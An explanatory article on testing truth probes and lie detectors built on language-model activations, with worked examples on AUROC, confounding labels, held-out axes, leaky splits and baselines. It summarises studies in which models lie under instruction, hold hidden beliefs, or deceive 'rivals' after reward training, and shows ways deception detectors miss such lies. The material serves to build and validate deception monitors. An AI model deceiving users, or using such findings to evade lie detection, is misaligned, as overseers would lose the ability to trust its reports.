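# Choosing what to hold out when testing truth probes: topic, format, polarity, language and speaker

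## What a truth probe measures and why random test splits are not enough

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true. Language models sometimes produce false text even when their activations contain enough information to identify it as false, and researchers hope to use probes to catch some of those errors and lies. A probe often scores close to perfect on data that resemble its training examples, but its scores on other data range from near perfect to far worse than guessing. Anyone who tests a probe therefore has to decide how the test data should differ from the training data, whether in subject matter, format, negation, language or speaker.

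### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which computes a token's new vector from its previous one and the vectors of the tokens before it. These intermediate vectors are called activations. The two models that Azaria and Mitchell studied in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) each have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector.

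Information in such models flows only forward. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the example of "The earth is round", where the vector for "round" can contain information from the whole sentence but the vector for "The" can contain nothing about "round". Most probes therefore take one vector at or near the end of the statement, from one chosen layer.

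Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found suitable positions to probe by experiment. They ran a model on the true claim that Toronto is in Canada and stored its activations. Then they ran it on the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, swapped in the stored activations one position and layer at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Swaps at the statement's last word and at its full stop were among those that moved it. They chose the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

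A linear probe turns the chosen activation *h* into a single number:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *w* is a vector of weights with the same number of entries as *h*, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and *b* is a constant. With *h* = (2, 1), *w* = (1, −0.5) and *b* = −0.5, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. The vector *w* is the truth direction, and statements whose activations lie further along it score higher. Training sets *w* and *b* using labelled statements. Logistic regression chooses the values that make the scores, converted to probabilities between 0 and 1, fit the labels as well as possible. A simpler method sets *w* to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. The probe then classifies a statement as true if its score is above a cutoff, often zero.

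The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones score 1.2, −0.3 and −1.0. The true statement scores higher in seven of the nine true–false pairs, all except 0.9 against 1.2 and 0.4 against 1.2, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A perfect ranking gives 1, chance gives 0.5 and a complete reversal gives 0. An AUROC well below 0.5 is an inversion. An inverted probe still tracks something related to truth, because flipping the sign of every score turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*.

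AUROC does not depend on the cutoff. Adding 5 to all six scores above leaves it at 0.78, but a probe with its cutoff at zero would then classify every statement as true. Azaria and Mitchell found a milder version of this problem on sentences that one of their models had generated. Their best-performing layer had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64% at the standard cutoff. Accuracy rose to 71% after they used some of these sentences to choose a higher cutoff.

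### Early history, 2022–2023

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for the answers to yes-no questions in a model's internal activations rather than in its output. Their method, which needs no labels, attaches both "Yes" and "No" to each question and searches for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions probabilities that sum to one and are far from 0.5. On ten datasets, each split at random into 60% for training and 40% for testing, it averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers.

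Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 labelled statements on six topics, from cities to chemical elements. They trained a small non-linear network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for one language model and 83% for the other. Marks and Tegmark then showed that linear probes could generalize between quite different simple statements. In the two larger models they tried, probes trained on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of claims about Spanish vocabulary.

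Doubts about truth probes date back to the first successes. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the labelled method on another model and confirmed that it did well on new topics, but most of the probes did worse than chance on negated statements. Success on one kind of unfamiliar data was a poor guide to success on another. These accuracies were measured on models that are now several generations old.

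### Three targets

The literature uses "truth probe" and "lie detector" for classifiers with three different targets, so a test result is hard to interpret without knowing which target it concerns.

The simplest thing a truth probe can measure is whether an input statement is true. Marks and Tegmark study only this, excluding answers to questions, insincere opinions and cases of compliance, such as a model that answers "Paris is in Egypt" because the user asked for a wrong answer. The label depends on facts about the world, so for a statement about where a city is, it can be checked in an atlas.

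Another target is whether the model's own answer is correct. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, tested something close to this, using multiple-choice science questions with answers supplied by the benchmark. They averaged the difference between activations for right and wrong answers over fifty questions and used the result as *w*. On new questions, this direction reached an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model assigned to each answer. However, when a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions, using the direction's score to choose among them did no better than taking the model's default answer.

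The most demanding target is whether the model states something it believes to be false. The label then depends on the model's beliefs as well as the facts, so the tester needs evidence of those beliefs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, sampled five answers to each question from the model in its ordinary assistant role and dropped the questions on which those answers disagreed with the facts. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, after verifying those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. On these models, detectors that had worked on prompted lies lost much of their accuracy,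 including every detector based on activations. Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception, because Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found models that reliably mislead without saying anything false.

A statement's truth, an answer's correctness and a model's honesty are different targets for a probe, and they can differ even in ordinary cases. One of Azaria and Mitchell's examples is the claim that Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco, is in Niger. If a model writes this because it lacks the correct information, the statement is false and the answer is wrong, but the model isn't lying. If a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" because it was instructed to deceive, the statement is true and the answer is correct, but the model is lying. A disagreement between a probe and the model's output doesn't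 prove that the model is lying either. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on three question sets and found that in most disagreements at least one of them was uncertain. Confident disagreements were common on only one of the sets.

The same change to the test data therefore requires different work depending on whether the probe targets truth, correctness or lies. Translating a test set into French doesn't change whether "Paris is in France" is true, so the old truth labels still apply. A lower score then suggests a problem with the probe or gaps in what the model knows in French. For correctness, the tester has to collect and grade the model's answers again, because it may answer some questions differently in French. For lies, the tester must also recheck what the model believes, or honest mistakes will be labelled as lies. Having a character make the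 claim raises a further problem for lies only, because the tester must decide whose beliefs count. Von Klinski and colleagues chose those of the ordinary assistant, partly because a user who reads a falsehood is exposed to it whatever role the model was playing.

### Five axes

An axis is one way inputs can vary. It is held out when the test data take values on it that never occur in the probe's training data. Suppose a probe was trained only on plain, affirmative English sentences about where cities are, such as "Paris is in France". Each row below changes one thing about that sentence.

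| Axis | Held-out example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Paris hosted the 1924 Summer Olympics. | true |
| Format | Question: Which country is Paris in? Answer: France. | true |
| Polarity | Paris is not in France. | false |
| Language | Paris se trouve en France. | true |
| Speaker | A travel agent says, "Paris is in France." | true |

Negation reverses the label, so a probe that responds to the words "Paris" and "France" but is unaffected by "not" will score false negated sentences above true ones. Changing the topic replaces the whole claim, and the model may have learned less about the new topic. In the last row, the label records whether the quoted claim is true, not whether the travel agent said it.

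### How a probe passes a random split

The standard test in machine learning shuffles the labelled data, trains a classifier on most of it and tests on the rest. This shows whether the classifier has memorised its examples, but not which property it relies on, because any regularity in the whole data set appears in both parts. The danger is that the classifier relies on a confounding label, a property that matches truth in the training data but may not match it elsewhere.

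In a toy data set, let each activation have two entries, *h* = (*t*, *c*). *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *c* is 3 if the two place names often occur together in print and −3 if they rarely do. The training data are 50 true claims about famous cities, whose names often appear next to their countries', and 50 false claims with a random country filled in. All the true claims have *c* = 3 and all the false ones have *c* = −3. *w* is the average true activation minus the average false one, which is (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6), and *b* can be 0.

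| Statement | True? | Names often together? | *h* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | (1, 3) | 20 |
| Paris is in Peru. | no | no | (−1, −3) | −20 |
| Strasbourg is in Germany. | no | yes | (−1, 3) | 16 |
| Nuuk is in North America. | yes | no | (1, −3) | −16 |

On any random split of the training data, each true claim in the test portion scores 20 and each false one −20, so the AUROC is 1. On a new set made only of claims like the last two rows, the AUROC is 0. A probe with *w* = (1, 0), which uses *t* alone, would have an AUROC of 1 on both. Only statements on which truth and common pairing disagree can distinguish the two probes, however much data of the original kind is added.

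Real training sets have this problem too. In the city statements that Marks and Tegmark used, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability that their largest model assigned to the text, and in their Spanish vocabulary set the correlation was 0.95. Marks and Tegmark removed one confound by sampling the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that an ending such as "China" did not indicate whether a statement was true. Other confounds are harder to remove. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could have tracked instead of truth while scoring about as well on the early data sets, among them "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". They argue that people can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and that those statements tend to be widely accepted and easy to check.

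*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) deliberately builds a confounding label. In its game, a prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With allies, the true bit always matches the answer the task calls for. For a model that had learned the game through reward training, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the bit, though this probe also had about twice as many examples. A random split of the ally trials would not have separated two probes fitted for one model under different system prompts. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The game is artificial, since the prompt states the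 answer and a probe may just pick up a stored copy of it, but it clearly shows that probes with equal validation scores can behave in opposite ways.

The same gap appears in less contrived data. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of true and false text. Each probe scored above 0.95 on random splits of its own kind, but those trained on ordinary true and false statements fell to about 0.55 on answers that a model had changed to please a user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. The activations therefore contained a direction that worked for every kind, but the narrower training sets did not favor it.

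## Choosing axes from the probe's intended use and its training data

Test data can differ from training data in endless ways, and a tester can afford to try only a few. The choice should depend on the job the probe is for and on what its training data leave open. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Write down what the probe should detect, and on which inputs.
2. List how those inputs differ from the training data.
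3. List the confounding labels that the training data cannot separate from truth.
4. Among the differences, give priority to those that separate a confounding label from truth.

### Stating the use

Suppose a shop wants to flag false claims by a sales assistant built on a language model, and the only available probe was trained on English sentences about cities. The shop's inputs differ from the training data on every axis. The claims are about products, they appear in chat replies, some contain "not", some are in French, and the assistant speaks for a seller who wants it to exaggerate. The shop must also decide whether to catch all false claims or only lies.

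Testing a probe without specifying its intended use can hide failures. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector whose AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 on replies that followed an instruction to deceive, but between 0.53 and 0.72 on replies that were deceptive without such an instruction. The uninstructed replies made up less than a tenth of the deceptive replies in the test data, so a single pooled score would have hidden most of the failure. A test set containing only instructed lies would have missed it entirely, however varied the topics.

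Sometimes the data needed to test a difference don't exist. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* scored its probes on three further kinds of lie, but only one of its four models had data for all three. An untestable difference still belongs on the list, marked as untested.

### New values and changed correlations

Some differences between training and test data are much more revealing than others. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift for image classifiers. In a diversity shift, the test data contain feature values that never occur in training, such as a new style of drawing. In a correlation shift, the feature values also occur in training, but their relation to the label has changed. The paper's example of a correlation shift is a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green, where each colour goes with one label in training and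 the opposite label in testing.

Both shifts can be measured. Let *p*(*z*) and *q*(*z*) be the shares of training and test items that have value *z* of some feature, and let *p*(*y*|*z*) and *q*(*y*|*z*) be the shares of those items that have label *y*. For a feature with a few separate values, the definitions of Ye and colleagues become:

diversity shift = ½ Σ |*p*(*z*) − *q*(*z*)|, summed over values found in only one of the two sets

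correlation shift = ½ Σ √(*p*(*z*) *q*(*z*)) × Σ |*p*(*y*|*z*) − *q*(*y*|*z*)|, where the first sum runs over values found in both sets and the second over labels

Both shifts lie between 0 and 1. In the toy data from the previous section, the true training claims pair names that often occur together in print, and the false ones pair names that rarely do. If half the test claims are false common pairings like "Strasbourg is in Germany" and half are true rare pairings like "Nuuk is in North America", then common and rare pairings each make up half of both sets, and the diversity shift on this feature is 0. However, a common pairing is always true in training and always false in the test, so the sum over labels is |1 − 0| + |0 − 1| = 2. The same holds for rare pairings, so the correlation shift is ½ × (½ × 2 + ½ × 2) = 1, the maximum.

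Translating the training claims into French instead also produces the maximum diversity shift, ½ × (1 + 1) = 1 on the language feature, but it doesn't change the relation between common pairing and truth. The toy probe, which relied mostly on common pairing, could score perfectly on the French set and still get every claim like "Strasbourg is in Germany" wrong.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, examined established benchmarks that researchers use to test whether classifiers depend on unreliable correlations. On most of them, classifiers that did better on familiar data also did better on the shifted data. If a classifier does well on familiar data because of an unreliable correlation, its score should fall when a shift breaks that correlation, so this pattern suggests that the benchmarks leave the harmful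 correlations largely intact. Probe testers can use the same check by comparing validation and held-out scores across many probes. If the two rise together, the held-out set probably doesn't test whether the probes rely on a confounding label.

Another way to rank tests is by their distance from the training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) does this for probes that estimate how reliable a model's output is. It varies the training data in five stages, from data of the same kind as the test data to a single dataset from a different task. This is a sensible way to estimate how quickly a probe degrades, but the most distant test isn't necessarily the most diagnostic. For example, "Paris is not in France" differs from a training sentence by only one word, but that word reverses the relation between how often the two names appear together and whether the sentence is true.

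### When truth and the prescribed answer are the same label

In the toy data, a few cities where the competing label differed from truth would have exposed the confound. Jayabahu describes a case where no example of the kind used in training could expose it, because the competing label matches truth on every such example.

It is the game from the previous section, in which the model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and reverse it for a rival. The user also supplies a code for the reply, such as L for 0 and K for 1, whose letters change from trial to trial, so no letter consistently stands for one value. The prescribed answer is the one that the rules of the game call for:

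| Listener | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Training a probe requires activations and labels. On ally trials, the true bits and the prescribed answers are identical, so fitting a truth probe and fitting a prescribed-answer probe are the same calculation and produce the same weights. More ally trials, a better optimizer, or validation on further ally trials will not distinguish the two. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. It applies whenever someone trains a probe only on situations where the model should answer truthfully and then uses it where the model may be deceiving. The argument shows that the score's meaning is ambiguous, but it does not establish whether the activations contain two separate directions or which reading of the score will hold up on new data.

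On rival trials the two readings make opposite predictions, and their AUROCs must sum to one. Pick one rival trial with true bit 1 and another with true bit 0, both at random. As a truth probe, the probe succeeds if the bit-1 trial scores higher:

truth AUROC = P(bit-1 trial higher) + ½ P(tie)

On rival trials, the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0. As a prescribed-answer probe, the same probe succeeds if the bit-0 trial scores higher:

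prescribed-answer AUROC = P(bit-0 trial higher) + ½ P(tie)

When the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, the truth AUROC and the prescribed-answer AUROC add up to 1, whatever the model. Both compare the same pairs of trials, but they count opposite trials in each pair as the correct winner, and a tie counts as half for each. For example, suppose two bit-1 trials score 0.2 and 0.5 and two bit-0 trials score 0.4 and 0.9. The bit-1 trial scores higher in only one of the four pairs, 0.5 against 0.4, so the truth AUROC is 0.25 and the prescribed-answer AUROC is 0.75. A truth AUROC near zero therefore cannot by itself show that a model has hidden or lost the truth, because it also means that the probe tracks the prescribed answer almost perfectly.

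The AUROC of 0.006 in the previous section is the average of the unrounded scores from three training runs of Google's 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B, each with a different random seed. After each run, the model answered rivals falsely on every evaluated trial and allies truthfully on at least 99.8%. On rival trials, the ally-fitted probes scored 0.000, 0.010 and 0.006 at the final layer, while the mixed probes, fitted on both kinds of trial, scored 1.000 every time. The ally-fitted probes still ranked rival trials correctly at layer 16 of 42 and began to fail around layer 24.

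Inversion isn't inevitable either. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and ally-fitted probes on those models had truth AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Identical labels don't determine how the probe behaves on rival trials, so only testing it on those trials can show this.

Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers of examples, so it is unclear how much of the mixed probes' advantage came from separating the labels and how much from their larger training set. Mixed fitting also requires labelled deceptive examples, which someone building a monitor may not have for a model with no known cases of deception.

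Jayabahu tested whether the mixed probe merely reads a copy of the bit in the prompt by having the model work the bit out from the lengths of two queues. The probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but in this version it stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. That delay is evidence against simple copying. However, the model in this version was only instructed to deceive, and it lied on just 55% of rival trials. Its ally-fitted probe fell to 0.374 at worst, a much weaker inversion.

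### Listing confounding labels and measuring the overlap

Most confounding labels overlap with truth only partly, and a tester can measure the overlap. The tester can look for them in how the training data was produced: who wrote the true and false examples, which prompts preceded them, and how much probability the model assigns to each text. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that in the training data of several earlier lie detectors, the system prompt alone predicted the label.

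In one common design, the model answers the same questions once under an honest instruction and once under a deceptive one. A probe trained to recognise the deceptive instruction detects lies only to the extent that the instruction and the lies coincide. Jayabahu gives a formula for this overlap. If the model lies at rate *d*₁ under the honest instruction and *d*₂ under the deceptive one, the instruction label and the lie label agree on ½[(1 − *d*₁) + *d*₂] of the trials that call for a lie. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% and 68.8% of such trials, so the labels agreed on ½ × (0.882 + 0.688) = 78.5%. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so its labels agreed completely and no test on those trials could have distinguished an instruction detector from a lie detector.

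The more often two labels agree, the more examples a test needs. If they agree on a share *p* of the examples, getting *n* disagreements takes about *n*/(1 − *p*) examples. For 25 disagreements, that means 100 examples at 75% agreement, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%. At 100%, adding more examples of the same kind doesn't help, so the tester has to use a different kind. Jayabahu treats this as a rough screen, since 25 disagreements may still be too few for a precise score.

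No list of confounding labels will be complete. Von Klinski and colleagues built separate tests for three of them: text likelihood, the beliefs of a character the model is playing, and instruction compliance. One detector, which uses the model's activations at its reply to the question "Did you lie?", passed all three tests almost perfectly on Gemma 4 31B. But its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers both followed a prompt to play a character who denies basic facts, so something other than those three labels must have affected its scores.

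### What makes an axis useful

An axis is worth holding out as a test of what a probe measures if it meets three conditions:

- Truth labels stay well defined along it.
- The model still knows the relevant facts.
- At least one confounding label changes its relation to truth.

Scoring a probe requires well-defined labels. If the model hasn't learned the facts being tested, a low score may reflect that gap rather than a fault in the probe. The usual check is to ask the model the same question in a plain setting. If every confounding label keeps the relation to truth it had in the training data, a probe that relies on one of them can still pass.

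Moving to a new topic often leaves any such relation unchanged. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied whether a model's answer is correct and whether the model itself judges it correct, two labels that usually agree. They disagree if, for example, a model answers 197 to "What is 14 × 14?" and then judges that answer correct. Lu sampled eight answers per question from four models, using a large set of questions about mathematics and film actors. When a question had both right and wrong answers, Lu took one of each, asked the model whether each was correct, and kept the pair only if both judgements were confident. For each subject, Lu then computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones.

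Lu then applied each direction to the other subject, using only the answers on which correctness and self-judgement disagreed. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, with an AUROC for correctness between 0.13 and 0.43. The two labels mostly agree on ordinary questions, so a direction could score well on a new subject despite this problem. Lu selected questions that the models answered inconsistently, so the experiment doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in normal use.

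The five axes meet the conditions to very different degrees:

| Axis | Do truth labels carry over? | Does the model still know the facts? | What can separate from truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Yes, for checkable facts | Check each topic | Often nothing, unless the tester picks items such as popular misconceptions |
| Format | Yes, if the claim stays the same | Usually | Text likelihood, if the surrounding text favors wrong answers |
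| Polarity | Yes, after reversal | Yes, the fact is the same | Text likelihood and word association |
| Language | Yes, if the translation is accurate | Check each language | Often nothing, because translation keeps the same names together |
| Speaker | For truth, yes; for lies, only after deciding whose beliefs count | Check in the ordinary assistant role | The speaker's beliefs, the prescribed answer and instruction compliance |

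Polarity is the easiest strong test to run. When Marks and Tegmark added "not" to their statements, the strong positive correlation between truth and text likelihood turned negative, at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish vocabulary. This happens because the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

A change of format can have a similar effect if the tester designs it to. Von Klinski and colleagues put wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers before the test question, which made a false answer the more likely continuation. Simply turning statements into questions would not have done this. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain factual statements still reached 0.982, while one trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell to 0.399.

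For topic and language, the test items usually have to be chosen more carefully to expose a confound. Both are still worth holding out if the intended use requires them. A shop with French customers has to know whether its probe works in French, even if a good French score is weak evidence of what the probe measures.

The tester should run the same frozen probe on every chosen axis and report each result separately. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that pooling different kinds of shifted data can make accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data appear to rise together. Similarly, an average dominated by new topics could hide an inversion on negated statements.

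## Building a test that changes one axis at a time

With the axes chosen, the tester needs test data that differ from the training data on one axis and match them on everything else. Otherwise a lower score has several possible causes. Take a negation test for a probe trained on city statements. Suppose the tester has 300 facts about which country a city is in, writes a true and a false statement for each, and then writes a negated version of both. Two hundred facts go to training and 100 to testing:

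| Version | 200 training facts | 100 test facts |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Fit the probe and choose its layer and threshold | Frozen probe: familiar score |
| Negated | Fit a reference probe | Frozen probe: shifted score. Reference probe: attainable score |

The main comparison is between the frozen probe's two scores. The reference probe helps to explain any gap between them.

### Matched versions of the same facts

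Every test fact should appear in every condition, in both a true and a false version. Then a gap between conditions can't come from one set having more obscure cities or longer names. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) uses 4,000 items built this way from 500 medical exam facts, each written with a right and a wrong answer in four styles.

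Even matched texts can differ in two ways at once. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses the same statement bare and inside evaluation prompts, for example between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". Its probes read the last token, which is the statement's full stop in the bare version but part of "Answer:" in the others, so the prompt and the reading position change together. To separate them, a tester can first read the statement's full stop with and without the question in front of it. The activation there can already reflect the question, because each token's activation can draw on earlier tokens. The tester can then keep the prompt fixed and move the reading position to the end.

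A new topic needs new facts, unlike a change on any of the other axes. The tester can still match the sentence pattern, the length and the share of facts that the model gets right.

### Keeping each fact on one side of the split

All versions of a fact should go to the same side of the split. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained and tested a probe on pairs of near-identical prompts, one of which contradicted what the model had learned in training. A random split separated many pairs, putting one prompt in the test set and its partner, with the opposite label, in the training set. The probe's accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far worse than guessing. When Yen kept pairs together, it was 0.56.

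Leakage can raise or lower a score. "Paris se trouve en France" has the same label as "Paris is in France", so a probe that has memorised the English sentence may pass the French test without tracking truth. On negated sentences, the same memorisation produces errors because the labels flip. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested a classifier that uses only the words of a statement. After training on Marks and Tegmark's city statements, it was right on only 35% of their negated versions, because it had memorised pairs of cities and countries.

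Leaky splits are easy to overlook in published data. *PRISM* (2026) audits a probe meant to detect whether a model's reasoning shows awareness of being tested. In the split that the released code produces, 676 of the 1,370 test examples had their partner in the training data, and 194 of the 685 positive test examples also appeared in the training data word for word. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that similar leakage inflated results in its earlier versions. Its code now includes a check, a few lines long and worth copying, that no question has answers in both the training and test sets.

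### Choosing the layer and threshold in advance

A tester who tries every layer on the shifted data and reports the best one has used the test data to build the probe. This can change the result a lot. For example, Yen applied the conflict probe to a model that was splitting biographies into separate claims, to distinguish 108 claims in which the model had restored the original year from 62 in which it had copied an altered one. The AUROC was 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.98 at layer 28.

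The 0.98 is less impressive when compared with random directions. Yen scored the same claims along 1,000 random vectors, and at layer 28 the middle 95% of their AUROCs ran from 0.09 to 0.91. The range is probably this wide because the two groups of claims differ along directions in which the activations vary a lot, so almost any vector separates them to some extent, with either group scoring higher. After Yen corrected for testing 21 layers, only layer 28 beat the random directions, and only under two of the three ways of drawing them. Scoring random directions takes very little compute and is a useful check on any small test set.

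Familiar data may not identify the best layer either. On held-out data of the kind it was trained on, Yen's probe was more accurate at layer 20 than at layer 28 (0.88 against 0.82), but on the biography claims layer 20 reached only 0.63. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, most layers did about equally well on familiar data, but middle layers did much better than early or final ones on unfamiliar data. The tester can set a rule beforehand, such as using a middle layer, or choose the layer on a separate shifted set that is excluded from the reported results. A plot of every layer's score is still informative if it marks the layer chosen in advance.

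The threshold needs the same treatment. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the tester should also report how many true and how many false statements the frozen probe classifies correctly. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that ordinary typing errors lowered the AUROC of a probe for malicious prompts only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but cut the share of malicious prompts it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from 97.4% to 85.4%.

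### Frozen probes, refitted probes and the attainable score

Training a new probe for each condition makes results harder to interpret, though it may seem fairer because the activations change too. A difference between two conditions may then come from the activations or from the probes.

Jayabahu tested this with the secret-bit game, using one model under 15 system prompts that told it in different ways to deceive rivals. Jayabahu trained a probe on the ally trials under one prompt and froze it. For each of the other 14 prompts, Jayabahu refitted a probe on that prompt's own ally trials and scored both probes on the same rival trials. The frozen probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while the refitted probes' ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted probes' scores alone could suggest that some prompts make the model hide the truth. The widest gap, described in the first section, was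 between 0.080 for the refitted probe and 0.986 for the frozen one.

Differences in the model's behaviour don't explain the spread of the refitted scores. Under two of the prompts, the model deceived rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Jayabahu compared all 12 pairs of prompts whose deception rates were within five percentage points. The median difference in AUROC was 0.335 with refitted probes and 0.025 with the frozen probe, which had scores for ten of the pairs. Ally trials don't separate the true bit from the prescribed answer, so small changes in the training activations may be enough to switch a refitted probe from one to the other.

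A frozen probe's low score can also wrongly suggest that the activations no longer encode the information it was trained to detect. Jayabahu fitted directions on both ally and rival trials in the original game, then applied them to the version where the model has to work out the bit. On one model the AUROC fell to 0.282, while probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000.

Jayabahu recommends reporting frozen and refitted scores together. For a test of one axis, the most useful refitted probe is the reference probe in the table above. The tester trains it on the shifted versions of the training facts, which gives it as many examples as the original probe, and scores it on the shifted versions of the test facts. Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes were not reference probes, because they were fitted only to ally trials and scored on rival trials.

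If the frozen probe scores 0.60 on negated statements and the reference scores 0.95, the activations contain usable information that the frozen probe misses. If the reference also scores 0.60, the model may not represent whether negated statements are true, or a linear probe may be unable to detect it. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* found the first pattern on its question-answering and summarisation data, where linear probes could still do well if trained on each kind of data separately.

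A high reference score doesn't guarantee that a probe detects its intended target. Yen's reference probes scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on every contrast, including one that only separated claims drawn from two versions of the source text. They may have been detecting an easy feature that has little to do with that target.

### What the words alone predict

A text-only baseline shows how well a classifier can do without the language model. The tester trains it on the words of the probe's training statements, chooses its settings without using the shifted data, and then scores it on the shifted test statements without changing it further.

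Garg did this for several of Marks and Tegmark's experiments, using single words, adjacent word pairs and short strings of letters. The figures below are accuracies, so guessing gives 0.50. The probe scores are those Marks and Tegmark published for Llama 2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Training statements | Test statements | Text-only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
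| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish vocabulary | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Negated Spanish vocabulary | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, affirmative | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the wording of number comparisons gives the baseline no help with Spanish vocabulary, so the probes' 0.97 must come from something else in the activations. Garg expresses such results as the share of the available headroom that a probe recovers:

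share = (probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

With a ceiling of 1, the first row gives (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94.

In the last row, by contrast, the baseline got every "smaller than" statement wrong. Garg attributes this to cues that reverse between the two sets. For instance, "than fifty" suggests that the second number is small, which makes a "larger than" statement more likely to be true and a "smaller than" statement more likely to be false. The raw scores are more informative here than the headroom formula, because flipping a coin would recover half of the headroom. The smaller model's probe scored 0.07, almost as low as a classifier relying on the reversed cues. The larger model's probe scored 0.55, little better than guessing, so it neither followed the cues consistently nor tracked truth.

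On a random split of the "larger than" statements, the text-only baseline reached 0.99, so a probe that scored 0.99 on the same split would give no evidence of using anything beyond the words. But the baseline is useless for predicting Spanish vocabulary, so the tester has to run it on every shift, not just on familiar data.

The memorised pairs arose because the third row's test set reuses the training cities. Splitting by fact would stop those particular pairs from pulling the baseline below chance.

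Benchmarks with longer answers often contain stronger wording cues. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.715 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, from six features that capture only negation, hedging, length and similar properties. Without the count of negations, it fell to 0.641. *PARALLAX* (2026) tests a baseline that compares the wording of correct and invented answers, and reports 0.98 on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and 0.71 on a medical one. If an internal method only matches this baseline, its score is no evidence that it detects anything beyond wording. *PARALLAX* treats such a score as explained by the text, which goes slightly too far, because a probe may reach the same score using something other than wording. A tester could check this by building a set on which the wording cues point to the wrong answer.

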